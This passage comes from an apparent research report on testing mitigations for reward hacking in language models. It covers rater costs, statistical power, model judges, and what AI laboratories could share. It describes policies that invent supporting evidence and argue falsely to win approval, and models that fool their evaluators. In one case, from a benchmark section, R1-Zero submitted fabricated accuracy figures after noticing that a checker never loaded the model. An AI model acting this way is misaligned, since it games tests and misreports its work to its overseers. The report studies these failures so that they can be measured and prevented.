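|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, pass on the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

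Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The question-answering policies had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. The programming policies wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes that people usually check for. A mitigation study that used approval as its gold reward would have recorded all three as successes.

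The evaluators worked under time limits, and each policy answered only 250 questions, so the exact sizes of these effects may differ in other settings. But the training rewards were ordinary, and nobody instructed the policies to deceive.

Raters also tend to favour responses that agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that matching a user's views is one of the strongest predictors of human preference. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecked three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A study that uses human judges should therefore record whether the user's claim was true, because a preference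 for agreement is harmful only when the claim is false.

### How many judgments a comparison takes

Suppose raters see one response from each of two policies and pick the better one. If the policies are equally good, each wins 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate that differs from 50% by δ, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 1.96 / δ²

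judgments. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Independent judgments | With four judgments per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 784 | 1,254 |
| 52.5% | 3,136 | 5,018 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 31,360 |

The last column is larger because judgments about the same prompt are correlated. With m judgments per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the total number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 1.6 for four judgments and a correlation of 0.2. Judging new prompts is therefore more useful than judging the same prompts again, unless good prompts are scarce.

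The same formula applies to raters. Some people consistently prefer longer or more confident answers, which favours certain arms. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is only 0.02, the number of judgments needed nearly doubles.

Comparing two arms directly can take far fewer human judgments than comparing each with a common reference. On AlpacaFarm, Ono and colleagues' method raised their larger policy's win rate by only 2.9 points. Confirming that gap through a common reference would take about 4,700 judgments per arm, or 9,400 in total, because both win rates have sampling error. A direct comparison would take about 2,300 in total.

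A full study in the style of Gao and colleagues, with eight arms and six checkpoints per arm, needs 48 comparisons with the starting policy. At 3,136 judgments per comparison, that is about 150,000 judgments, or about 240,000 with four judgments per prompt. Collecting more judgments does not reduce the variation between training runs, which takes more seeds.

Human evaluations in published work are often far smaller. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) used 150 judgments from 15 people, a sample that can reliably detect only a win rate above about 61%. Its test checked whether people chose four answer options equally often, which they did not, and the baseline was a model with no fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that the whole training recipe helped, but does not isolate the effect of the mitigation.

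### What a judgment costs

Published prices per judgment vary almost a hundredfold, mostly because some tasks take seconds and others minutes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $0.083 per label for short TikTok comments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to compare each pair of responses, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

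Careful reading takes longer. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Prolific, which recruits research participants, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour and charges academic customers a fee of one third on top of that, according to its page *What is your pricing?* At the $12 rate, the total is $16 an hour, or $1.86 per comparison.

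Researchers also pay for judgments they can't use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 of 972 judgments after removing incomplete work and failed attention checks. At that rate, the price of a usable comparison rises to $2.20. The loss was much larger in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested how well people and models interpret the word "they". Crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 usable ones. Carefully recruited students were cheaper, at $69.

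| Kind of judgment | Price each | 150,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained team, mixed difficulty | $0.10 to $0.70 | $15,000 to $105,000 |
| Long responses on Prolific, after exclusions | $2.20 | $330,000 |
| Questions about a passage, 3 minutes | $1.50 to $3 | $225,000 to $450,000 |
| Correctness of a program, 10 minutes | $1 to $9 | $150,000 to $1.35 million |

The last two rows use the pay that Wen, Zhong and colleagues offered, which depended on whether the evaluator was right. By comparison, eight small training runs with five seeds each would take 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200 at the assumed price. At 419 seconds each, 150,000 judgments would also take 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work. No mitigation study is likely to pay that much, so researchers have to use human judgments where they add the most.

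### Letting a model judge most of the pairs

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many from a model. The model judge scores a large set of N pairs. People score a separate random sample of n pairs, which the judge scores too. The estimated win rate is

average judge verdict on the N pairs + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the n pairs

with each verdict recorded as 1 or 0. The first term is precise but may be biased. The second measures the bias and removes it.

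If the two policies are about equal and the judge disagrees with people on a share D of pairs, with errors in both directions equally common, the variance of the estimate is

0.25/N + D/n

With 500 human labels, 10,000 judged pairs and 15% disagreement, the variance is 0.000025 + 0.0003 = 0.000325. With n human labels alone it would be 0.25/n, so the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 0.25/0.000325 ≈ 770 human labels.

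A 15% disagreement rate is optimistic for open-ended answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with people on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and the two agreed on only 68.3%. At that rate, the formula implies that 500 human labels combined with the judge's 10,000 verdicts are only as precise as 380 human labels alone, because the judge's disagreements add more noise than its verdicts remove. With these sample sizes, the simple method helps only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than about 24% of pairs.

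A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms and picks the weight that gives the smallest variance. With r = 1 − 2D, the correlation between judge and human verdicts in this setup, the labels are then worth

n / (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

which is never less than n.

| Agreement with people | Example | Worth of 500 labels, simple method | Worth with the best weight |
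|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | narrow, well-defined labels | 1,350 | 1,520 |
| 85% | the example above | 770 | 940 |
| 80% | best possible if raters err 20% of the time | 590 | 760 |
| 68% | GPT-5.2 on chatbot preferences | 380 | 570 |

The first row uses a figure from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), where the average of two model judges' labels matched human annotations on 92% of audited examples. The third row follows from the consistency experiment, because even a judge that knew every rater's settled preference would disagree with raters on the fifth of judgments they got wrong.

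The judge is worth using only if these gains exceed its cost. GPT-5.2 labelled the short TikTok comments for about $0.001 each. If a pair of long responses costs twenty times as much, 10,000 pairs cost $200. At 85% agreement, the judge adds the equivalent of 440 human labels, worth almost $1,000. At 68%, it adds the equivalent of about 70, worth $160, and the group would do better to spend the $200 on more human judgments.

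A constant bias in the judge does no harm, because the human sample corrects it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, a Llama judge gave personalized responses an average rating of 4.02, while people gave them 3.18. The two agreed only weakly on individual items, with a rank correlation of 0.38, which limits the gain from using the judge.

Each arm needs its own estimate of the correction. Suppose the judge overrates one arm by 2 percentage points and another by 8, because the second policy has learned habits that the judge scores too highly. A single correction estimated from both arms together subtracts 5 points from each. The first arm then looks 3 points worse than it is and the second 3 points better, so two equal mitigations appear 6 points apart.

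Training can easily produce such a difference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained for long enough against a model evaluator learned to get the evaluator to approve incorrect solutions, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Using a different judge for evaluation only partly helps, because the policies in Wong and colleagues' experiments also misled judges they had never trained against.

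Making a separate correction at each of the 48 points, with 500 labels per point, would take 24,000 human judgments and cost $53,000. At 68% agreement, that could be enough to detect a win rate of about 56% at each point. Researchers can instead use the gold model to produce the full curves and have people judge one or two checkpoints per arm to test whether the gold model ranked the arms correctly.

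*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to rankings of many models. Its estimator, PP-Rank, weights the judge separately for each pair of models, so the judge counts for more on pairs where it is reliable. Evaluators can also send more raters to close contests. A judgment on a pair that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, which keeps frequently chosen pairs from dominating the result. In simulations, PP-Rank reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if the judge is imperfect, evaluators must keep collecting some human judgments at random.

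### What pooling saves

Pooling helps because a judgment between two arms also carries information about the others. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A probably beats C. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the comparisons to estimate one score per arm.

Suppose eight groups each bring one mitigation, and every pair of arms receives the same number of judgments. With K arms, the combined estimate needs only 2/K as many judgments per pair as a separate test of that pair would. For eight arms, 784 judgments per pair give the same precision as 3,136 in a separate test, so the 28 pairs need about 22,000 in total. A group working alone would also need about 22,000 to compare its own method with the other seven at that precision. If the eight groups split the pooled judgments equally, each collects about 2,700.

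If a ninth group joins later, its arm needs 784 judgments against each of the existing eight arms, or about 6,300 in total. The raters may have changed by then, so the maintainer should have some old pairs judged again to check that the results still match.

The saving depends on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly right. The model can fail if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance because each wins on a different kind of prompt. Sargent and colleagues point out that the estimated ranking can then depend on which pairs were sampled most, no matter how many judgments there are. Collecting the same number of judgments for every pair removes that dependence, and the direct results for each pair show whether the model fits.

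### Existing platforms

The largest shared source of human preferences is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. According to Sacra's investment-research profile *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, it had more than five million monthly users by 2025, who use the models for free in exchange for votes.

Even that volume of judgments does not settle narrow questions. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026, the data on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were only enough to place the top model somewhere between 1st and 29th.

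Arena has other limits as a judge of mitigations. Users bring their own prompts, so two arms of an experiment may get different questions. Users also vote for answers they like, and in experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, policies trained on Arena votes gained approval without becoming more accurate. According to Sacra, Arena has also sold evaluations since September 2025 to the laboratories whose models it ranks, which creates a conflict of interest whether or not it has affected any result.

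Public datasets avoid the conflict but contain no judgments on the responses of newly trained policies. They are still useful as examples of how to collect judgments. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged every pair, so researchers can measure how much the two groups' judgments differ.

### Rules for a pool

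The pool should use the testbed's hidden prompts so that every arm is judged on the same questions. Raters should see two responses in random order, with nothing to identify the method or the group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions may bias many raters in the same direction, and that checking agreement between raters won't remove this bias. Each session should therefore mix pairs from all the groups, to spread any such bias over all the arms.

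Every group should use the same written instructions, fixed before collection starts. Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions largely arbitrary and knew of no public research on its effects, so the maintainer should first try two versions on a small batch. Raters should also record how strong each preference is, because slight preferences were much less consistent than strong ones in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

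Some questions in the pool should have known answers, so that groups can measure whether a policy misleads its raters. For one of the policies of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. Detecting a rise of that size takes only 65 wrong answers from each policy, and a policy that is wrong half the time would give about that many in 130 questions.

As a second check, experts judge some of the open-ended pairs without a time limit. About 235 pairs per arm can reveal a 10-point shift between expert and ordinary verdicts if the two groups disagree on 30% of pairs. Each pair covers two arms, so eight arms need 940 pairs. Experts can also miss errors, so the pool needs questions with known answers too. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries.

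| Part of the pool | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 pairs of arms, one checkpoint each | 21,952 | $48,300 |
| Repeats to measure consistency | 2,195 | $4,800 |
| Questions with known answers | 1,040 | $2,300 |
| Experts without a time limit, at $9 | 940 | $8,500 |
| Total | 26,127 | $63,900 |

Each of the eight groups would pay about $8,000. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team of fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week, so a similar team would need roughly two to three months. Strictly correcting for testing all 28 pairs would double the figures in the first row, but the groups can avoid most of that increase by specifying in advance the few comparisons they care about.

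Paying raters a fixed amount per item rewards them for hurrying, which can lower data quality. Prolific pays the same base reward however long a task takes, so the pool should set the reward for the expert subset based on the longest reasonable completion time. Some raters may also paste the pairs into a chatbot. This is especially harmful in prediction-powered inference because it makes the model judge look more accurate than it is and shrinks the correction for its errors. The maintainer can look for raters whose verdicts match a public model's far more often than other raters' verdicts do.

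Raters should know before they start whether the pool will publish their judgments, whether anyone may train models on them, and whether they may see disturbing material. A single consent form and ethics approval for the whole pool would save each university from preparing its own, although some will require a separate review.

The maintainer should release some of the judgments so that groups can calibrate their model judges, and keep the rest hidden for final scoring, as with the testbed's gold standard. It should also log every request and limit each group to a few scored submissions a year. Old judgments can still be used to test new model judges, but a new mitigation always needs new judgments because its policy produces responses that no one has rated.

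The organization that runs the pool, like the testbed's maintainer, should have no mitigation of its own in the comparison. It should not sell services to the groups it ranks, and it should publish every result, even if a group would prefer to withdraw it. A small board with a member from each group could approve changes to the prompts, instructions and budget, but members should not vote on decisions about their own group's arms.

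## What could AI laboratories release without revealing secrets?

The largest policy in the first release of the testbed would have 20 billion parameters, and collecting more human judgments would not raise that limit. AI laboratories routinely train much larger policies and keep records of the runs. Some of those records would show whether a mitigation that works best on small policies also works best on large ones, and a laboratory could publish several of them without giving competitors much useful information.

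### What laboratories hold

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, which mention model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. One assessor also gets records of training interventions. So at least one laboratory already stores much of the material listed here.

| Laboratory material | What it would settle | What it would reveal | How to limit the exposure |
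|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs with and without a mitigation | whether rankings from small policies hold at scale | compute and training recipe | publish relative effects only |
| Retired reward models | whether real reward models fail as synthetic proxies do | biases in the preference data, weaknesses the current model may share | wait for a replacement, share under an agreement |
| Intermediate checkpoints | when gold reward peaks and when hacking starts | the recipe, and models without their final safety training | use older models, or let outsiders sample on the laboratory's machines |
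| Failed mitigations | which ideas outsiders can skip | research directions | name the family and the relative effect, after a delay |
| Human evaluations | whether a reward model still agrees with people late in training | users' prompts, labelling instructions | publish percentages, use public prompts |

Results on failed mitigations may be the most undervalued thing laboratories could release. Suppose laboratories test 100 mitigations, of which 25 work, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 2.5% chance of showing one that isn't there. They would find about 20 real successes and 2 false ones. About 73 of the other 78 mitigations don't work, and if nobody publishes those results, outside groups will test some of them again. Retesting all 73, at 14 runs each and 40 GPU-hours per run, would take about 41,000 GPU-hours, or more than a year on four GPUs.

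To make a list of failures useful, the laboratory should state whether the untreated run had passed its peak and name the features of the recipe that might explain each failure.

A laboratory could summarize its human evaluations in a few numbers. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 75% of response pairs from the starting policy and 60% of pairs from the final one. With 1,000 pairs from each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the drop would be clear. Part of the drop may occur because the final policy's responses are more alike and therefore harder for anyone to rank, so the laboratory should also report how often two people agree on the same pairs.

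### Ratios in place of curves

Gao and colleagues published full curves of gold reward while working at OpenAI, but they first rescaled the scores to make reward models comparable, which also hid the raw scores. They used small models from the GPT-3 series, whose parameter counts revealed little by 2022. A laboratory would be less willing to publish such details for its current models.

It could hide them by measuring everything against the untreated run. Take the best-of-n curve R = d(a − b·d). Let x be the distance as a fraction of the distance to the curve's peak, and y the gold reward as a fraction of the peak's height. The untreated curve becomes

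y = 2x − x²

whatever a and b are. A laboratory that rescaled each arm by its own peak would therefore publish the same parabola every time and tell outsiders nothing. The mitigated arm has to use the untreated arm's units. If the mitigation multiplies a by α and b by β, its curve is

y = 2αx − βx²

with a peak at x = α/β and a height of α²/β. In the first best-of-n example, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. The mitigated peak is 28% higher and 60% further out, and the mitigation overtakes the baseline at x = 0.8. An outsider learns the whole comparison from two ratios and can't recover a or b. The untreated reinforcement learning curve also loses its coefficients under this rescaling, becoming y = x(1 − log x).

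A single absolute figure can reveal the values that relative reporting hides. If the laboratory also said that the curves cross at 150 draws, readers could calculate that the untreated peak lies at about 1,400. The same applies to GPU-hours, which the laboratory can report as a fraction of the untreated run's total.

Readers can't tell from ratios alone whether the run was ten or a thousand times larger than the testbed's. The laboratory could give a coarse range for policy size, such as "above 100 billion parameters", and run the same mitigation on the testbed's 14-billion-parameter policy. Outsiders could then check the small result themselves and see whether the ratios changed with scale. Both results need intervals over seeds, in the same relative units.

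### Reward models that outsiders can use

Aouad and colleagues at MIT used NVIDIA's open reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold standard for their study of preference data. Because NVIDIA had released the weights, the researchers did not have to train a gold model or pay for labels, and any other group can repeat the work with the same model.

An open reward model also lets anyone search for its errors, as Bukharin and colleagues did. This helps research, but it is a risk for a laboratory that still uses the model, or a successor, in training. Retiring the model doesn't fully remove the risk, because a successor trained on much of the same preference data may have learned the same biases.

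Before releasing an old reward model, the laboratory can collect responses that the model wrongly rates highly and score them with its current one. If the current model also rates them highly, the laboratory should delay the release and fix the weakness. If it doesn't, the release exposes little about the current model's weaknesses. Even then, an agreement that limits use to research would help, since competitors can learn from a public reward model which answers the laboratory's raters preferred.

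The best version for the testbed would be a large and a small reward model that the laboratory trained on the same human comparisons. Researchers could then measure how a real proxy's errors change with its size. The planted biases in CHERRL and the label flips in earlier studies only imitate such errors.

### What two related open models can show

DeepSeek released two 671-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and pretraining but different post-training. DeepSeek-V3 received mostly supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero received reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared how often the two cheat.

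The benchmark gives a model a shell, a Python interpreter and a folder of files, and asks it to do multi-step work in one of four task families, such as filtering logs or speeding up a program. The folder contains the kinds of shortcut that ordinary evaluation code leaves open, not flaws planted for the test. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the submission checker, noticed that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

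A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the right answer on hidden data, and fixed rules are used to search the logs for six kinds of exploit. The benchmark reports correctness and exploits separately, so a run can be marked as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three wrong flags and no missed exploits.

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
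|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimization | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

Chance can't explain the overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero. V3's confidence interval is 0.1% to 2.6%, which matches about 2 exploits in 275 scored attempts, and R1-Zero's is 10.0% to 18.5%, which matches about 38 in 275. The sample sizes in Thaman's paper, 240 single steps and 35 chains of tasks per model, also add up to 275. But two exploits can't produce non-zero rates in four families, so V3's family rates must come from another calculation or from additional runs. The execution logs that Thaman plans to release should show which.

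The cause of the gap is less certain. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning, but it also lacked the supervised stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and either difference could make it cheat more. Thaman calls the comparison observational and treats it as evidence about whole training pipelines. In pairs from other companies, the model with more reinforcement learning also cheated more. GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of attempts, while OpenAI's o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning, cheated in 11.8%. Those models also differ in capability and in ways that their developers haven't published.

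A laboratory could supply the cleaner comparison by releasing several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run that began with an instruction-tuned model. If cheating rose steadily across them, the missing supervised stage couldn't explain the increase. Releasing two arms trained from the same starting checkpoint, one with a mitigation, would also show what the mitigation does at this scale. The V3 and R1-Zero pair can't show that, because neither model was the mitigated version of the other.

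The benchmark tested one mitigation, a hardened environment with protected files, stricter checks and less file access. Averaged over 13 models, it cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success. The test didn't require any laboratory to reveal secrets. Thaman also shares some of the graders and hidden data only under a short access agreement, which would also suit retired reward models.

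### Alignment failures as a shared problem set

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers and 28 people worked on the same set of alignment failures. Laboratories could release a set like that, with fixed scoring and the human results. Other groups could then test their own mitigations on the same failures and compare their results with the human ones.

A detailed description of a failure in a model that customers use could help someone trigger it. Anthropic could avoid this risk by reproducing the failure in an open-weight model and publishing that model instead. It would also have to keep some failures and the scoring data private, like the testbed's gold standard.

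The human baseline would support only rough comparisons. With 28 people split into two groups of 14, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least slightly more than one standard deviation. Researchers also couldn't use a problem set to learn how a failure changes with model size unless the laboratory reproduced the same failure at several sizes.

### Training a model without seeing its weights

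A laboratory can also let outsiders train its models through an interface. The outside group sends prompts and a reward function, and the laboratory runs the training and returns the policy's responses. This would be enough to test length corrections, ensembles and monitors that subtract points, because they change only the reward. Testing Wu and Tang's shortcut penalty would require access to the policy's activations, and testing a KL penalty would require the laboratory to expose that setting.

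*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, argues that outside safety researchers should have models as good as those that laboratory employees use. Its author is mostly interested in using the models to speed up research and doesn't expect the lack of fine-tuning access to matter much. A commenter replies that people who study models, rather than use them, need interfaces for fine-tuning and for reading internal activations. The commenter is right about tests of mitigations, because the runs with and without the mitigation both require training the policy.

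The same commenter grants that such interfaces could leak intellectual property and make misuse easier. But laboratories will want similar protections against their own employees, and if there are only a fifth as many outside users as employees, the added risk should be small. Another commenter recalls that OpenAI shared GPT-4's base model with outsiders fairly freely, while laboratories were much more reluctant to share models trained for helpfulness but not safety. A test of mitigations could start from a base model, which may be easier for researchers to get.

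### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Some outside groups already had weaker, supervised access. OpenAI had let them test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For a 2025 risk report, Anthropic showed METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and allowed interviews with staff. In a later review, METR (2026) nonetheless judged that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

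Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

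OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Comparison of training methods |
|---|---|---|
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | one run, so no second arm |
| Apollo Research | whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight, and whether they did | before and after an intervention, from checkpoints and records |
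| Transluce | quality of the tests that OpenAI uses after training | none |
| Goodfire | model internals during training runs | none announced |

None of these assignments includes training the same policy with and without a mitigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the closest one, in which a team of six worked inside OpenAI for four months. Earlier joint work had found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. Outsiders can't get this kind of result without intermediate checkpoints.

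Comparing checkpoints from before and after an intervention is still a weak test, because the policy also kept training in between. The laboratory could fix this by returning to the earlier checkpoint and continuing without the intervention. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, repeating the last tenth would take 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 at the assumed price. The assessors could then publish one ratio comparing the two continuations, with an interval if the laboratory ran each one more than once. This would show only the mitigation's short-term effect, so a method that works slowly might look useless.

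Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. For a mitigation, the claim could be that a monitor halved test tampering without lowering the true success rate. METR's October proposal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), goes further and says outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee, including training code. With that access, METR could run small paired experiments on the laboratory's own training recipe.

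OpenAI's terms fall short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that METR's assignment is narrower than its proposal and that assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

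### Why laboratories refuse

Anthropic withholds compute and training details because some are commercially sensitive and others could help malicious actors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks about its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

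A test of mitigations avoids many of these objections. Both arms use the same architecture, so outsiders don't need to know it to interpret the comparison. The laboratory can report compute as a fraction of the untreated run's, without revealing the absolute amount. The recipe is harder to hide because the mitigation is part of it, and a laboratory with an effective method may want to keep it secret. Laboratories could avoid this problem by publishing results for methods that outsiders invented.

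Secrecy can also conflict with the purpose of the assessment. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. For example, competitors would like to see a laboratory's reward function, but nobody can judge whether a policy exploited it without knowing roughly what it rewards. Ratios are not enough in this case, and an evaluator has to see the reward function under a confidentiality agreement.

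Some evaluators accept the laboratories' caution. In the replies to *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee says that METR had publicly described its level of access only for models it had already reported on. One commenter defends this silence because a laboratory known to have given one group special access would face requests from others. Another replies that refusing requests has almost no downside. Silence about access would be a serious flaw in a comparison of mitigations, because readers need to know which runs the evaluator could have seen.

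### Selective release

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they did better than chance. In a footnote, they add that this contradicts some other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but outside readers can't tell how large the contradicting experiments were or which result to believe.

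Selective publication can make a useless method look good. If a laboratory compares twelve useless mitigations with the baseline, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better by luck, there is a 26% chance that at least one does. Publishing only that one would mislead readers even if every number in the paper were correct. A laboratory also has a commercial interest in showing its own methods work.

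The simplest protection against selective release is for a laboratory to publish how many comparisons it ran along with the results. This total reveals almost nothing to competitors, and an embedded evaluator could confirm from internal records that, for example, the laboratory ran twelve comparisons and released one. A stronger protection is to choose which comparisons to release before running them.

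The evaluator has to be independent for this to work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Evaluators of mitigation results should have the same rights.

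### What to ask for first

Each score below is a rating of how much evidence a release would provide, divided by a rating of how much secret information it would expose, both on a scale of 1 to 10. The ratings are rough judgments, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Rank | Release | Evidence | Exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed mitigations, with relative effects, after a year | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
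| 2 | Large runs with and without a mitigation, as ratios with intervals | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Agreement between reward model and people at several checkpoints | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Forked continuation of a large run, checked by embedded evaluators | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Alignment failures reproduced in open-weight models | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | Retired reward models, under an access agreement | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
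| 7 | Reinforcement learning interface for approved groups | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | Public checkpoints from a recent model's training | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | The reward model in current use | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

Laboratories could probably assemble the first and third items from existing records. The second may need a new untreated arm, because a developer that trusts its mitigation has little reason to train a large policy without it. At the assumed price, a 16,000 GPU-hour arm would cost about $32,000, and three seeds would cost about $96,000.

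## How would a preregistered comparison be run on a limited budget?

A group that compares seven mitigations, tries twelve settings for each and measures gold reward in several ways can nearly always find a comparison that its preferred method wins. Preregistration removes most of that freedom. Before the runs begin, the group writes down its hypotheses, measures, analysis and decision rules and files them with a service that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework, so readers can see which choices came before the results.

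Methodologists in psychology and medicine have recommended preregistration for more than a decade, but it remains uncommon in language processing (Liu and Tan, 2026, *TypedCSIP*). A handful of machine-learning researchers followed preregistered plans in 2026. None of them tested a mitigation for overoptimization, but the problems they ran into would also come up in a comparison of mitigations.

### What the plan must fix

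Suppose a group has 60,000 GPU-hours, worth $120,000 at the assumed price. Four GPUs would take about 20 months to provide that many hours, but the smallest AI for Science award from EuroHPC would cover them. The group wants to compare seven mitigations with an untreated baseline on the testbed's reward-model track.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Arms | baseline, KL penalty, ensemble, PIRA, length correction, information bottleneck, SignCert-PO, BSPO |
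| Tuning | 12 settings and 300 GPU-hours for every arm, including the baseline |
| Primary measure | gold reward at the best checkpoint, chosen on development prompts and scored on hidden ones |
| Smallest effect that matters | 0.125, a tenth of the baseline's peak |
| Seeds | five per arm, then three new ones |
| Stopping | every run uses its full GPU-hours |
| Exclusions | hardware and software failures only |
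| Verdicts | useful gain, no useful gain, no verdict |

Fresh human comparisons are not on the list because the labels would need a separate budget. The group picks the best checkpoint of every run, so the baseline already includes early stopping, and a mitigation can beat it only by reaching a higher peak.

The smallest effect that matters should be based on a decision somebody has to make. In the earlier best-of-n example, the baseline's gold reward peaked at 1.25, and a tenth of that is 0.125. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, a developer with 100,000 comparisons would need ten times as many to gain that much. A group testing a method that takes almost no extra resources to use could set a lower threshold, as long as it does so before seeing any results.

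The comparison should have only one primary measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes an early draft that tested the main prediction with two codings of the data and reported whichever came out significant. Two independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one false positive.

### Three possible verdicts

For each mitigation, the group calculates its average advantage over the baseline and a 95% interval around it. The mitigation shows a useful gain if the average is at least 0.125 and the whole interval lies above zero. It shows no useful gain if the whole interval lies below 0.125. Any other result is inconclusive.

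The threshold prevents a tiny but statistically significant difference from counting as a win. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared networks with and without memory on a small navigation game. The network with memory led by 25 percentage points. When he made the other network equally large and gave it the elapsed time in each episode as an input, the lead fell to 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0, corrected p = 0.041). His plan required 15 points, so he ruled the hypothesis unsupported. The rule here would class this result as no useful gain, because the top of the interval is far below 15.

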